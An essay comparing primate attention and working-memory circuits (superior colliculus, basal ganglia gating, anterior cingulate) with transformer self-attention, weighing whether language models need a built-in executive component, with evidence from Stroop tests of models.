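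The colliculus seems to influence how later parts of the brain use signals from visual cortex. Many researchers had assumed that it controls attention by changing how strongly neurons in visual cortex respond. Zénon and Krauzlis (2012), in *Attention deficits without cortical neuronal deficits*, tested this by recording from MT and MST, two areas of visual cortex that process motion. Monkeys pressed a button when a cued patch changed direction and ignored changes in a second patch. When the researchers silenced the colliculus, the monkeys became much worse at detecting changes in the affected part of the visual field. Yet neurons in MT and MST still responded more to the cued patch and signalled the change of direction as well as before. So the usual effects of attention on these areas are not enough for an animal to attend.

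Later experiments found changes further along in the cortex. In *Midbrain activity supports high-level visual properties in primate temporal cortex*, Bogadhi, Katz and colleagues (2019) recorded from a region of temporal cortex where attention has an especially large effect. Silencing the colliculus reduced their index of this effect by 45.9%, from 0.11 to 0.06. If they defined the index in the usual way, attention had raised the neurons' firing by about 25% before the silencing and raised it by only about 13% during it. In *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons*, Katz and Krauzlis (2025) found that the effect of attention in the frontal eye field also shrank. This is slightly puzzling because the frontal eye field sends feedback to visual cortex, and Krauzlis and colleagues had argued in 2013 that a change there should therefore have shown up in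 MT and MST.

The colliculus could also affect decisions through the caudate, a part of the basal ganglia that receives signals from both the colliculus and the cortex. Herman, Arcizet and Krauzlis (2020), in *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity*, followed 141 caudate neurons while silencing the colliculus on the same side of the brain. The share that preferred a cue on the opposite side of the visual field fell from 45% to 16%. Silencing the colliculus on either side of the brain impaired the monkeys' performance, but only silencing it on the same side as the neurons reduced this preference. This is some evidence that the drop reflected a specific link between the colliculus and the caudate rather than the monkeys' worse performance, though only four of the 13 sessions tested the other side.

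Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, tested which of the two regions matters more for this kind of attention. In the same two monkeys, they used injections to silence the colliculus 46 times and the frontal eye field 23 times, and ran 30 sham sessions. The frontal eye field is larger, so the same dose might silence less of it. They therefore measured how well each injection had worked by how much it slowed eye movements towards the affected side. For every extra 100 milliseconds of slowing, the monkeys' detection of changes on that side fell, relative to the other side, by about 31 percentage points with the colliculus silenced, but only 8 with the frontal eye field silenced.

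This comparison is valid only if an equal slowing of eye movements reflects an equal loss of function in both regions. If so, a midbrain structure that all vertebrates share contributes more to this task than the frontal eye field, one of the best-known attention areas in the cortex. But the task was simple, and the frontal eye field might matter more when the instructions are complicated.

Most of this evidence comes from a single research group, usually working with two monkeys at a time. Results from other species don't always match. *Functional modulation of primary visual cortex by the superior colliculus* reports that silencing the colliculus in mice causes changes in the visual cortex. This may be because mice compute saliency in the colliculus more than primates do.

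Evidence from people is limited because strokes rarely damage just one part of the thalamus. Finsterwalder, Demeyere and Gillebert (2017), in *Deficit in feature-based attention following a left thalamic lesion*, review work on patients with damage to the pulvinar, who had trouble judging the tilt of a striped pattern only when a conspicuous distractor appeared with it. Silencing the pulvinar in monkeys likewise impaired their judgement of colours only when a distractor was present.

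Finsterwalder and colleagues also tested a 45-year-old woman whose stroke extended into the left thalamus. She had to respond to one stream of digits and ignore another. Conspicuous distractors caused her unusual difficulty when the streams differed in colour, but not when they differed in location. Her case suggests that the thalamus may help select by colour as well as by place, though one patient isn't enough to show how it normally works.

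### How much of the circuit is innate

The basic parts of the circuit are very old. Birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish can attend selectively even though they have no neocortex (Krauzlis, Bogadhi and colleagues, 2017, *Selective attention without a neocortex*). AlphaGalileo's *Study reveals that the basic mechanisms of visual attention emerged* dates the shared midbrain design to more than 500 million years ago. Learning seems unlikely to explain a brain structure that fish and people share.

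Some of the wiring also depends on molecular markers. In *Defective response inhibition and collicular noradrenaline enrichment in mice*, Mathis, Savier and colleagues (2014) found that mice with a duplicated map in the colliculus were worse at holding back responses.

Experience then adjusts the priorities. People look more often at places where targets have appeared before, and monkeys attend to objects that used to bring rewards. Premise 1 requires this combination of a built-in circuit and learned content. It is harder to tell whether any priorities are also innate, and researchers have mostly studied this with faces.

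Human newborns prefer to look at three dark shapes arranged like two eyes above a mouth. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) cites evidence of this preference within minutes of birth. Newborns may already have seen a face by then, but chicks hatched in complete darkness, which have never seen one, also approach the face-like pattern. The chicks prefer it to other patterns with more elements at the top than at the bottom, so a preference for top-heavy shapes can't explain the result. Neurons in a higher area of the chick brain respond strongly to the pattern, and much less when it is upside down or asymmetrical.

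The colliculus might provide the equivalent in primates. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, tested 146 neurons in the colliculus of two monkeys and found faster and stronger responses to drawings of correctly arranged facial features than to drawings of the same features scattered. They suggest that the colliculus contains a template for faces. But the neurons responded just as strongly to upside-down faces, unlike the chick neurons. The monkeys were also adults that had been seeing faces all their lives.

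In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) found that neurons in the colliculus began to prefer faces within 50 milliseconds, well before the face areas of the cortex did. Silencing the lateral geniculate nucleus almost abolished the neurons' visual responses, which means that the signals depend on early visual cortex. Despite their speed, then, these responses don't provide evidence for a direct route from the eye, though a newborn might still use one that matters less in adults.

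The main evidence against innate face areas comes from a 2017 study by Michael Arcaro and colleagues. They raised macaques without letting them see faces, so the monkeys' human carers wore welding masks. Brain scans later showed that the monkeys had not developed normal face patches, the areas of temporal cortex that respond especially strongly to faces. The monkeys also showed no particular interest in looking at faces. In an earlier study, however, Japanese macaques raised for months without seeing faces still preferred them. *Face processing in animal models* (Sgadò, Pross and colleagues, 2024) reports that these monkeys at first liked human and monkey faces alike, and later preferred whichever kind they had been allowed to see.

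The two studies disagree about whether monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that long deprivation may disturb development, so the monkeys in Arcaro's study could have lost a preference they were born with. They also note that the monkeys in the comparison group looked at faces before they had face patches. Both studies still suggest that experience shapes the adult system. The chicks provide better evidence for an innate preference than the monkeys.

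Premise 1 doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. Even Buckner, who would reject an innate template for faces, could accept an innate circuit that can select any object.

### How self-attention differs

A transformer also has a dedicated selection mechanism, self-attention, which its designers built in before training. Self-attention weights some information above the rest, and the important differences from the brain's circuits are in how it does this.

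Animals have to select partly because their eyes can point at only one place and their bodies can do only a few things at a time. Within the span of text it can take in, a transformer has a comparable limit only at the last step, where it has to output one next token. Tokens compete for weight inside each copy of self-attention, but each layer runs many copies side by side, and different copies can give the most weight to different tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers with 96 copies each, so it computed 9,216 sets of weights for every token.

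In the brain, brightness, goals and past rewards affect priorities through separate connections to the colliculus. In a transformer, all priorities come from the same attention scores. An instruction can still affect these scores, but only if training has created a way for earlier layers to pass information about it into the queries of later ones.

Brains and language models also differ in how they suppress what they don't select, though the difference isn't clear-cut. The brain has inhibitory cells, but it doesn't always select one signal by weakening the others. *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* (Wang, Herman and Krauzlis, 2022) found that a cue raised activity in the colliculus for the cued location without lowering it for other locations. In a language model, softmax automatically reduces the weight of competing tokens, but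 never to zero, so every token still contributes a little. A later layer can learn to cancel what an earlier one let through.

The brain can maintain priorities over time. In the caudate recordings by Herman and colleagues, about the same proportion of neurons preferred one side throughout the trial, including the delay before the dots changed direction. A transformer computes new attention weights in every layer for every token and doesn't carry the old ones forward. It does store the keys and values of earlier tokens, so an instruction at the top of a document remains available, but the network has to select it again each time it computes new weights.

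The brain also keeps selection partly separate from the content it selects. Krauzlis and colleagues point out that the colliculus maps places but not features, so other areas must supply what is at the selected place. This helps explain how silencing the colliculus could leave the motion signals in MT and MST intact. One copy of self-attention has a similar division, since queries and keys determine the weights while values carry the content. The division breaks down across layers, because the vectors in the tenth layer already contain whatever the first nine brought together. Disabling selection throughout the network would therefore ruin the content as well. The separation is incomplete in the brain too. In the temporal region that Bogadhi and colleagues studied, silencing the colliculus reduced the share of neurons that responded selectively to particular objects from 30% to 18%.

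Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that transformers have no built-in selection mechanism, but true if C is a separate component that keeps one lasting set of priorities for the whole network. In that case, a defender of the argument has to show that lacking such a component matters.

### Does a model that reads everything need to select?

One objection is that language models don't need these circuits, because a transformer reads its whole input in parallel. A person looking at the left side of a page can't read the small print on the right without shifting their gaze, but a transformer has access to both sides at once.

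This answer works if attention exists only to cope with limited senses, but the monkeys in the 2010 experiment could see both patches and still made mistakes when they used the wrong one. Any system that takes in relevant and irrelevant information together has to keep the irrelevant part from determining its answer. Reading everything at once can make this harder, because there is more to exclude.

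Language models do get distracted by irrelevant text. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models they tested were much less accurate. Adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped. In the same year Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models questions along with sets of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models were most accurate when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle of 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo was sometimes less accurate than with no documents.

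Those models are now old, but the next generation had the same problem. In July 2025 the software company Chroma published tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Adding a single passage that was on the right topic but didn't answer the question lowered accuracy. The Stroop failures that Patel and colleagues found on longer lists fit the same pattern. We can't tell from tests of these earlier models how much the problem still affects the best models of late 2026.

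Softmax is one possible explanation. If the relevant token scores 5 points higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens, its weight is e^5/(e^5 + *n*). That is 0.60 with 100 irrelevant tokens, but 0.015 with 10,000. To keep half the weight, the relevant token needs a lead of ln *n*, which is 4.6 points for 100 irrelevant tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million.

Training may be able to produce a lead that grows so slowly, and a network can also filter its input in stages, over many layers. But the scores in a trained network have an upper limit. Petar Veličković and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under fairly general conditions, this limit forces the weights to spread out as the input gets longer. Designers can counteract this by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with length, which changes the formula but doesn't require a separate component to select what to attend to.

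Distraction is only one reason why models do worse on long inputs. In 2025 Yufeng Du and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and replaced the irrelevant text with blank space. Performance still fell as the input got longer. In a second test they blocked the models from attending to the irrelevant tokens, and performance fell again. Since the researchers had already done the selecting in the second test, a better selection circuit could not have prevented the remaining errors.

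## Brain circuits that hold a goal and gate working memory

In the Stroop task, people are told once, at the start, to name the ink colour of each word instead of reading it. They have to follow that instruction through dozens of words despite the urge to read each one, so the brain must maintain the goal as well as select the ink colour. Working memory is the small amount of information that people hold ready for use over a few seconds. Gating determines when information enters working memory, stays there or is used.

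### A memory that is stable but quick to update

Working memory has to survive distraction, but it also has to change as soon as the goal does. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, describe this as a trade-off between stability and flexibility. One equation captures the problem:

m_t = g·x_t + (1 − g)·m_(t−1)

Here x_t is the new input, m_(t−1) is what memory held a moment ago, m_t is what it holds now, and g is the gate, a number from 0 to 1. The new input replaces the old content when g is 1, and the old content stays unchanged when g is 0.

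Suppose the numbers 5, 9, 2, 7 and 1 arrive one after another, each with an instruction to store it or ignore it. The memory starts at 0. The table compares a gate that follows the instructions with one fixed at 0.5.

| Input | Instruction | Gate that follows instructions | Memory with that gate | Memory with g stuck at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | store | 1 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 9 | ignore | 0 | 5 | 5.75 |
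| 2 | ignore | 0 | 5 | 3.88 |
| 7 | store | 1 | 7 | 5.44 |
| 1 | ignore | 0 | 7 | 3.22 |

When the gate works, memory always holds the most recent number that came with a "store", but it ends up holding a blend of all five numbers if the gate is stuck.

No other fixed value of g works either. An item enters memory with weight g, and each later item multiplies that weight by 1 − g, so after k distractors the weight is g(1 − g)^k. With nine distractors, the best fixed value is 0.1, which leaves the item with less than 4% of the total weight. If the gate opens for the item and closes for the distractors, the item keeps 100%. The gate therefore has to change from moment to moment, and it is hard to explain what controls it.

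O'Reilly and Frank (2006), in *Making working memory work*, complained that explanations of executive function often amounted to a homunculus, a little person inside the head who makes the decisions. Their computer model instead learns to control the gate to its own working memory.

### How the brain might work the gate

In the PBWM (prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory) model, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds information in working memory. In 1989 Shintaro Funahashi and colleagues briefly showed monkeys a spot of light, made them wait a few seconds, and then rewarded them for looking at where it had been. Some prefrontal neurons kept firing throughout the wait, and different neurons fired for different locations. In PBWM, neurons sustain this kind of activity by exciting one another. LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model* explains that the model divides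 these neurons into groups that can update separately, so one group can hold a goal while another takes in new information.

The basal ganglia control the gate. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes several parallel loops between the basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex, each with a gate that is closed by default. Neurons at the output of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus, which would otherwise excite the prefrontal cortex. When Go neurons in the striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia) fire, they inhibit those output neurons. The thalamus can then excite one group of prefrontal neurons, which lets new information into working memory. NoGo neurons have the opposite effect. In the equation, a Go signal pushes g towards 1 and a NoGo signal keeps it near 0.

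Dopamine trains the gate. Midbrain neurons release a burst of it when an outcome is better than expected, and less than usual when it is worse. In PBWM, the basal ganglia use these signals to learn when to open the gate, an action *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* likens to releasing a brake. If the model predicts a reward of 0.5 and receives 1, the error is +0.5, and the burst strengthens the connections that have just produced a Go signal. If it receives nothing, the error is −0.5, and the dip strengthens NoGo connections.

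O'Reilly and Frank tested the model on a task with two layers of memory. Digits and letters appear one at a time. If the last digit was 1, the target is an A followed by an X, and if it was 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. The model has to hold the digit in memory while letters come and go. Storing the digit brings no immediate reward, because any reward comes several symbols later. So a second part of the model learns which prefrontal contents tend to lead to reward, and it triggers dopamine as soon as such an item enters memory. The model learned the task and did well compared with standard neural networks of the time.

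Working memory also needs an output gate, because a person may hold several things in mind when only one of them should guide the next response. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank argue that input gating, output gating and movement selection all use the same basic operations. If so, an old circuit that evolved for choosing actions may now also control thought.

Brain scans give this account mixed support. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* used a powerful scanner on people doing the reference-back task, in which they compare each new symbol with a stored one and sometimes replace it. When the gate should have opened, activity rose in frontal and parietal cortex but not in the striatum, contrary to an earlier study. This partly fits a rival theory in which dopamine acts directly on the prefrontal cortex. But the study's comparisons between types of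 trial don't fully isolate the gate in the model. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* (Schroll and Hamker, 2013) also shows that influential models contradict one another on what each pathway does. We can therefore be more confident that the brain needs a gate than that the basal ganglia provide it.

### Detecting conflict and sharing the result

A gate can keep the goal "name the ink" in memory, but the goal may still be too weak to override the habit of reading the word. In 2001 Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects conflict between responses and signals the need for more control. Their model measures conflict by multiplying the activations of incompatible responses. If the word "red" in blue ink activates the answer "red" at 0.6 and "blue" at 0.5, the conflict is 0.30. If the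 word "blue" in blue ink activates "blue" at 0.9 and "red" at 0.05, the conflict is only 0.045. In the model, high conflict on one trial strengthens the goal's influence on the next. This would explain why a mismatched word usually interferes less after another mismatched word.

The evidence from damaged brains is inconsistent. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that four patients with damage to this region performed normally on the Stroop task and adjusted normally after difficult trials. In 2012 Sameer Sheth and colleagues reported that patients stopped adjusting their behaviour after trials with conflict once surgeons had destroyed part of the region to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. Posner describes experiments in mice in which suppressing the region lowered accuracy at every stage of learning a skill, so it may do much more than monitor conflict.

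A standard transformer has no separate conflict monitor. One could calculate a similar quantity by multiplying the probabilities of the two most likely output tokens. But the usual design doesn't feed the result back into the network to strengthen an instruction, so the model would have to learn another way to do so during training.

Global workspace theory describes what happens to information after the brain selects it. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness, and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neural version. On this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for a workspace of very limited capacity, which then broadcasts the winning process's content to all the others. Someone who smells smoke while reading can name the smell, remember the oven and walk to the kitchen, because language, memory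 and movement all receive the same content.

In Dehaene and Changeux's version, the broadcasting is done by neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. In 2025 a group that included supporters of rival theories published a test of this theory's predictions with 256 participants. The theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared, as the workspace updated, but the researchers mostly failed to find one. Their results also went against the main rival theory, so the study doesn't settle what the prefrontal cortex contributes.

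Whether a transformer lacks a workspace depends on which half of the theory matters, broadcasting or competition for limited capacity. A transformer can broadcast, since later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added to a token's vector, and later positions can attend to it. It mostly lacks the competition, except at the output, where it selects one token to add to the text. Every layer can then use that token for the next prediction. A model that writes out its reasoning passes through this bottleneck each time it generates a token.

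### How much of the control system is innate

The loops are the best candidate for a hardwired part. Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues found in 2011 that lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours over 500 million years ago, have basal ganglia with the same main pathways as mammals. As with the colliculus, learning is unlikely to explain this similarity. Neural activity still affects the details of the wiring. In 2012 Yevgenia Kozorovitskiy and colleagues stopped either the Go or the NoGo neurons in the striatum of young mice from releasing their inhibitory signal. Blocking the Go type reduced the number of excitatory connections that the striatum received, and blocking the NoGo type increased it.

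The gating policy, or the rules for when to open which gate, has to be mostly learned, because no genome could contain the rule that an X matters only after an A and a 1. People can also learn such a rule from one sentence of instruction, which PBWM doesn't explain by itself because it learns by trial and error.

Monkeys have these loops too, yet Posner notes that they still get about 25% of trials wrong on a version of the Stroop task after many weeks of training. Undergraduates get fewer than 3% wrong in less than one session. So even if general intelligence requires the loops, having them doesn't guarantee human-level control. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps people's larger prefrontal cortex, language, or both.

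Control also takes a long time to mature. According to Posner, how well children up to the age of seven resolve conflict depends mainly on the size of the right anterior cingulate. Their overall speed keeps improving until adulthood and depends on how well the brain areas involved are connected. This timing alone can't show whether control is learned or built in, because children practise it throughout these years, but a built-in programme can also unfold slowly, as puberty does.

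A simulation by Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, suggests that very little needs to be built in for control and habit to separate. Their artificial agent contains two identical networks that receive the same input. One proposes a default action and the other can override it. Training maximises

reward − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

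where π₀ is the default network's way of behaving, π is the control network's, and λ sets how much the penalty in brackets counts. L(π₀) measures how complicated the default behaviour is, and L(π|π₀) measures how far the control network departs from it. The agent therefore does best when the default network captures common behaviour simply and the control network steps in only when that pays.

The researchers trained the agent to go to one of two places, depending on a cue that indicated one place more often than the other. When they removed the control network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common place. Patients with prefrontal damage make similar mistakes, heading for familiar destinations instead of the one they were told to find, and they improve when someone keeps reminding them of the goal. On a Stroop task, the default network learned to attend only to the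 written word, ignoring the ink colour and the instruction.

The designers didn't program a habit or a goal into either network, but they did choose to use two networks, penalize only one for complexity, and let the other determine the final output. That is still built-in structure, though it is very general and a small genome could easily specify it.

### Why high heritability doesn't settle it

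The best-known twin study of executive control is "Individual differences in executive functions are almost entirely genetic in origin", published by Naomi Friedman and colleagues in 2008. They gave nearly 600 teenage twins nine tasks, three for each of three abilities: holding back a habitual response, updating working memory, and switching between tasks. Performance in all three areas depended partly on a common factor, which was 99% heritable. Some readers may think that twin studies like this one show executive control to be innate.

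Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, heritability is roughly twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. For the common factor to be 99% heritable, identical twins must correlate at about 0.99 and fraternal twins at about 0.5.

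But heritability concerns only the differences between people, so the figure doesn't show whether any of the teenagers were born with executive control. Everyone could learn their gating policies from experience, and the differences between people could still be almost entirely genetic if genes affected how well dopamine trains the gate. Posner lists several dopamine genes that studies have linked to the executive network, but acknowledges that many people have questioned whether such studies replicate.

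The 99% is the heritability of a statistical factor that the researchers extracted from what the tasks have in common. Scores on any single task are far less heritable, partly because they contain a lot of measurement error. Similar schooling may also have raised the 99% estimate.

So Friedman's result is weak evidence for premise 1. The lampreys are better evidence, because they share the circuit with animals whose experience is almost entirely different from theirs.

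### The claim that deep learning lacks this part

"Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex", a 2020 paper by Jacob Russin, Randall O'Reilly and Yoshua Bengio, listed four things that neural networks did badly and that neuroscientists associate with the prefrontal cortex: reasoning in several steps, recombining familiar elements in new ways, coping with new environments, and abstract planning. The paper proposed that designers borrow some of the region's principles, such as control signals that adjust many parts of a network at once according to the current goal.

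The paper's title is bolder than its argument. It appeared in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a 2020 ICLR workshop, *Bridging AI and Cognitive Science (BAICS)*, and presented the match between the two lists as a source of ideas, not as proof that networks could never acquire these abilities by other means. Language models have since become much better at multi-step reasoning and planning, largely with the same basic design, which removes some of the paper's evidence. But a model might reason well and still be bad at holding a goal against a strong habit, so that ability needs separate tests.

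Two papers from 2026 make the stronger claim. One, *Beyond Scaling*, compares today's language models to the back of the cortex, which stores knowledge and recognises patterns. It concludes that developers must engineer an executive layer because more pretraining will never produce one. Its main support is an analogy with patients who, after prefrontal damage, speak fluently and know a lot but can't carry out a plan with several steps.

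This analogy is flawed because the patients lost a part that the rest of their brain had developed to rely on, while a network that never had the part might have learned to manage without it. A better comparison would be people whose brains were damaged in infancy. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults with prefrontal damage from before the age of 16 months, who had normal basic cognitive abilities but behaved with little regard for future consequences. So the rest of a human brain doesn't always make up for the loss, even with decades of experience. This is the best evidence here for premise 3, but it comes from only two people, and a brain that has lost tissue is not much like a transformer in training.

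In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026), an independent researcher, compares the transformer to the hippocampus because self-attention retrieves related items from memory. He thinks researchers have mistaken one useful module for a whole cortex. In his view, self-attention has "no separable equivalent" of the basal ganglia's gate, because the attention weights are part of the same operation that retrieves the information. He also doesn't accept that a longer context window amounts to working memory. A transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens whether they matter or not, while working memory keeps a few chosen things and protects them.

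Seol is right that transformers have no separate gating component. He also argues that scaling can't make up for this, because a larger model of the same kind can only imitate the missing functions, and the imitation would be less robust. That claim needs evidence from trained networks, because it concerns how well they can perform these functions without separate components.

The history of AI also counts against the idea that networks need a built-in gate. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM, a network with gates, in 1997. The gated recurrent unit, a simpler gated network from 2014, uses almost exactly the equation above, with a learned rule that recomputes g at every step. Gated networks were standard for language until transformers, which have no such gate, replaced them. Seol would presumably answer that transformers won because they suit the available chips. This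 has some merit, since a transformer can train on all positions in a text at once, while a gated network has to process them one after another. But suiting the chips doesn't explain why transformers are so good at tasks that seem to need working memory.

*A Miniature Brain Transformer* (Jeong, 2026) added modules named after several brain regions to a small transformer with two memory banks. The banks began to specialise, one in recalling pairs of items and the other in arithmetic, only after a "prefrontal" buffer was added. Cross-talk between them then fell from 0.25 to about 0.002. The buffer follows the gate equation, but its g is a single learned number that is the same for every input. This makes the buffer a slowly moving average, like the stuck gate in the table, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a gate that responds to its input would add.

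### A small transformer that learned to gate

*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to gate without a built-in component for it. The team included Michael Frank, who worked with O'Reilly on PBWM. They used a text version of the reference-back task with two memory registers. Each item gives an instruction (store or ignore), a register and a symbol, and the network must indicate whether the symbol matches the one in that register.

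Suppose the first register holds 4. If the next item is "store, first register, 5", the answer is "different", and the register now holds 5. If a later item is "ignore, first register, 8", the answer is "different" again, but the register still holds 5. Both registers use the same symbols, so the network can't determine which register a symbol belongs to from the symbol alone.

The network had two layers with two copies of self-attention each, and no feed-forward units. After 60 passes through 100,000 training sequences, it answered every question correctly on 1,000 new ones. The best shortcut the researchers tried, which ignores whether a later item has replaced the stored symbol, answers only 80% correctly.

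The network's first layer combines the instruction, register and symbol of each item into a single vector. The second layer computes keys from these vectors, and the keys act as an input gate. Items marked "store" received 86.8% of the second layer's attention, and those marked "ignore" only 0.4%. The queries act as an output gate because they determine which register the network reads.

Attention weights can be misleading, so the researchers also intervened on the network. They ran it on a sequence, and again on a copy with one "store" changed to "ignore". Then they replaced the second layer's keys for that item in the original run with those from the altered run, changing nothing else. Attention moved away from the item every time, and the network gave the correct answer for the altered sequence. When they instead replaced the query with one for the other register, the network read that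 register every time.

This is a good reply to part of Seol's argument. Keys and queries are parts of one operation, but they took on different roles during training, and the researchers could close the input gate or redirect the output gate separately. So something in this network acts as a gate even though nobody built one in.

Unlike the brain, where an ignored item is supposed never to enter working memory, the transformer keeps every item and gives the ignored ones keys that later queries won't match. It also doesn't have to fit what it needs into a small store, and Traylor and colleagues call transformers obviously bad models of how people process sequences. These differences hardly matter for the four-premise argument, since a functional equivalent only has to do the job. They could matter for long texts, where thousands of ignored items each keep a little attention weight.

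Training didn't produce the gate reliably either. The researchers trained 20 more networks that differed only in their random starting values. Five got every test question right, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect networks also passed both intervention tests less than halfway through training. Many of the other networks failed them, with scores as low as 49%, so they had probably learned another strategy that usually works. Someone who looked only at the answers might have concluded that all 20 had a gate.

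The researchers didn't test whether the gate still worked with new symbols, more registers or longer sequences. A 2023 study by Bingbin Liu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would. They trained transformers on a simpler task, with one register and two possible symbols. The networks did well on sequences like the training ones, but made occasional errors on sequences of a different kind.

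The most serious limit is that this network trained only on the gating task, with a penalty that depended solely on its "same" and "different" answers. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and keeping track of what to store and what to ignore improves its predictions on only some of it. Traylor and colleagues showed that self-attention can learn to act as a gate. Testing whether ordinary language training also produces a gate would require the same kind of intervention on a full-sized language model, with an instruction in place of the register and a strong habit in place of the ignored symbols.

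## Tests of executive control in language models

In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in. This tests control because adults have practised reading words far more than naming their colours, so the written word comes to mind first and they have to hold it back. A word is congruent when its meaning matches its colour and incongruent when it doesn't. People are slower and make more mistakes on incongruent words, and psychologists use the size of the difference to measure control. Language models should face a similar conflict, because their training also involves much more reading than colour naming.

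In the flanker task, people must respond to one symbol despite competition from its neighbours. In one version, they press one button if the middle letter of a row is X or C, and another if it is B or V. In XXCXX, every letter is assigned to the same button, but in BBCBB, the four outer letters are assigned to the wrong one.

Neither task measures control alone. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences*, a study of people, reports that Stroop scores correlated with how quickly participants' brains responded to colours compared with words, even when participants were only looking at the stimuli. If perception accounts for part of the Stroop effect in people, it could do so in models too.

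### A collapse on long lists

Patel and colleagues posted a first version of their Stroop study in January 2025, and PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026. The main experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each image contained one to 40 words, and the model had to either read the words or name their colours. According to Dolan, the researchers used congruent words, incongruent words, a mixture of the two, neutral office-related words, and strings of the letter X.

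PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that on incongruent lists, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up better until 20 words, then fell to 24% at 40. TechRadar's *Un test psychologique classique met ChatGPT en échec* gives the scores at 20 words as 22% for GPT-4o and 76% for Claude, so Claude's accuracy had already dropped somewhat by then. People stay at about 95% even in tests lasting up to an hour.

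The models could still read the words almost perfectly and name the colours of congruent words on long lists. They were also nearly perfect at naming the colours of strings of Xs. When they failed, they read the word instead of naming its colour. Accuracy on incongruent words fell further on mixed lists, to nearly zero. Dolan reports 1% for GPT-4o at both 20 and 40 words and 10% for Claude at 40, probably on these mixed lists.

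In September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. PNAS Nexus describes the results as similar, and TechRadar reports that the newer models did only slightly better than the old ones. However, GPT-5 in Thinking mode could write and run a program that named every colour correctly.

The researchers attribute the failures to the models' architecture. Patel told Dolan that self-attention can only put a soft constraint on reading, by giving it less weight, while executive control would impose a hard one by inhibiting it from the outset. According to the abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News, the models also failed to increase control as interference rose. Making that adjustment is roughly the anterior cingulate's job in Botvinick's theory. In the preprint, Patel and colleagues wrote that brain-like control "could be crucial" for progress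 towards AGI, but in the published abstract they make the stronger suggestion that it is crucial.

Yet Patel told Dolan that with more training data, language models could probably handle longer lists reliably. He would count this as a gate for one task, learned from many examples, rather than the general control that people can apply without heavy training. So the disagreement is about how widely a learned ability would carry over to other tasks, and Stroop scores alone can't settle that.

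### Could the fault lie in seeing the colours?

The models in this study could identify the colours of strings of Xs, so an inability to see colour doesn't explain their failures on words. But a word's identity could still interfere with information about its colour during image processing, before any instruction has an effect.

In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on colour words printed in coloured ink. CLIP is a network that converts images and captions into vectors, with similar vectors for images and captions that match. Some vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use CLIP or a similar network to process the images. The researchers made an image for every combination of ten colour words and ten ink colours. For each image, CLIP had to choose the best of ten captions such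 as "The text is written in red". When the word and the ink colour differed, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time but the ink only about 20% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the letters so that they no longer spelled a word, it identified the ink about 78% of the time.

CLIP still shows a large gap between real words and meaningless strings, even though it only compares one image with ten captions and has no list to get through or goal to maintain. Changing the word alters CLIP's vectors much more than changing the colour does. The researchers could reliably shift its choices by editing the vectors along directions that encode words, but editing along directions that encode colours had far less effect.

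GPT-4o and Claude may process images quite differently. Their good scores on five-word lists also mean that enough colour information reached the rest of the network when there were few words. But an image of 40 words is much more crowded, and the colours might be lost before the rest of the network can use them. Showing a model 40 words in 40 separate images within the same conversation could test this. The model would have to maintain the goal for just as many words, but no image would be crowded. This would also be a fairer comparison with people, whose eyes settle on one or two words at a time.

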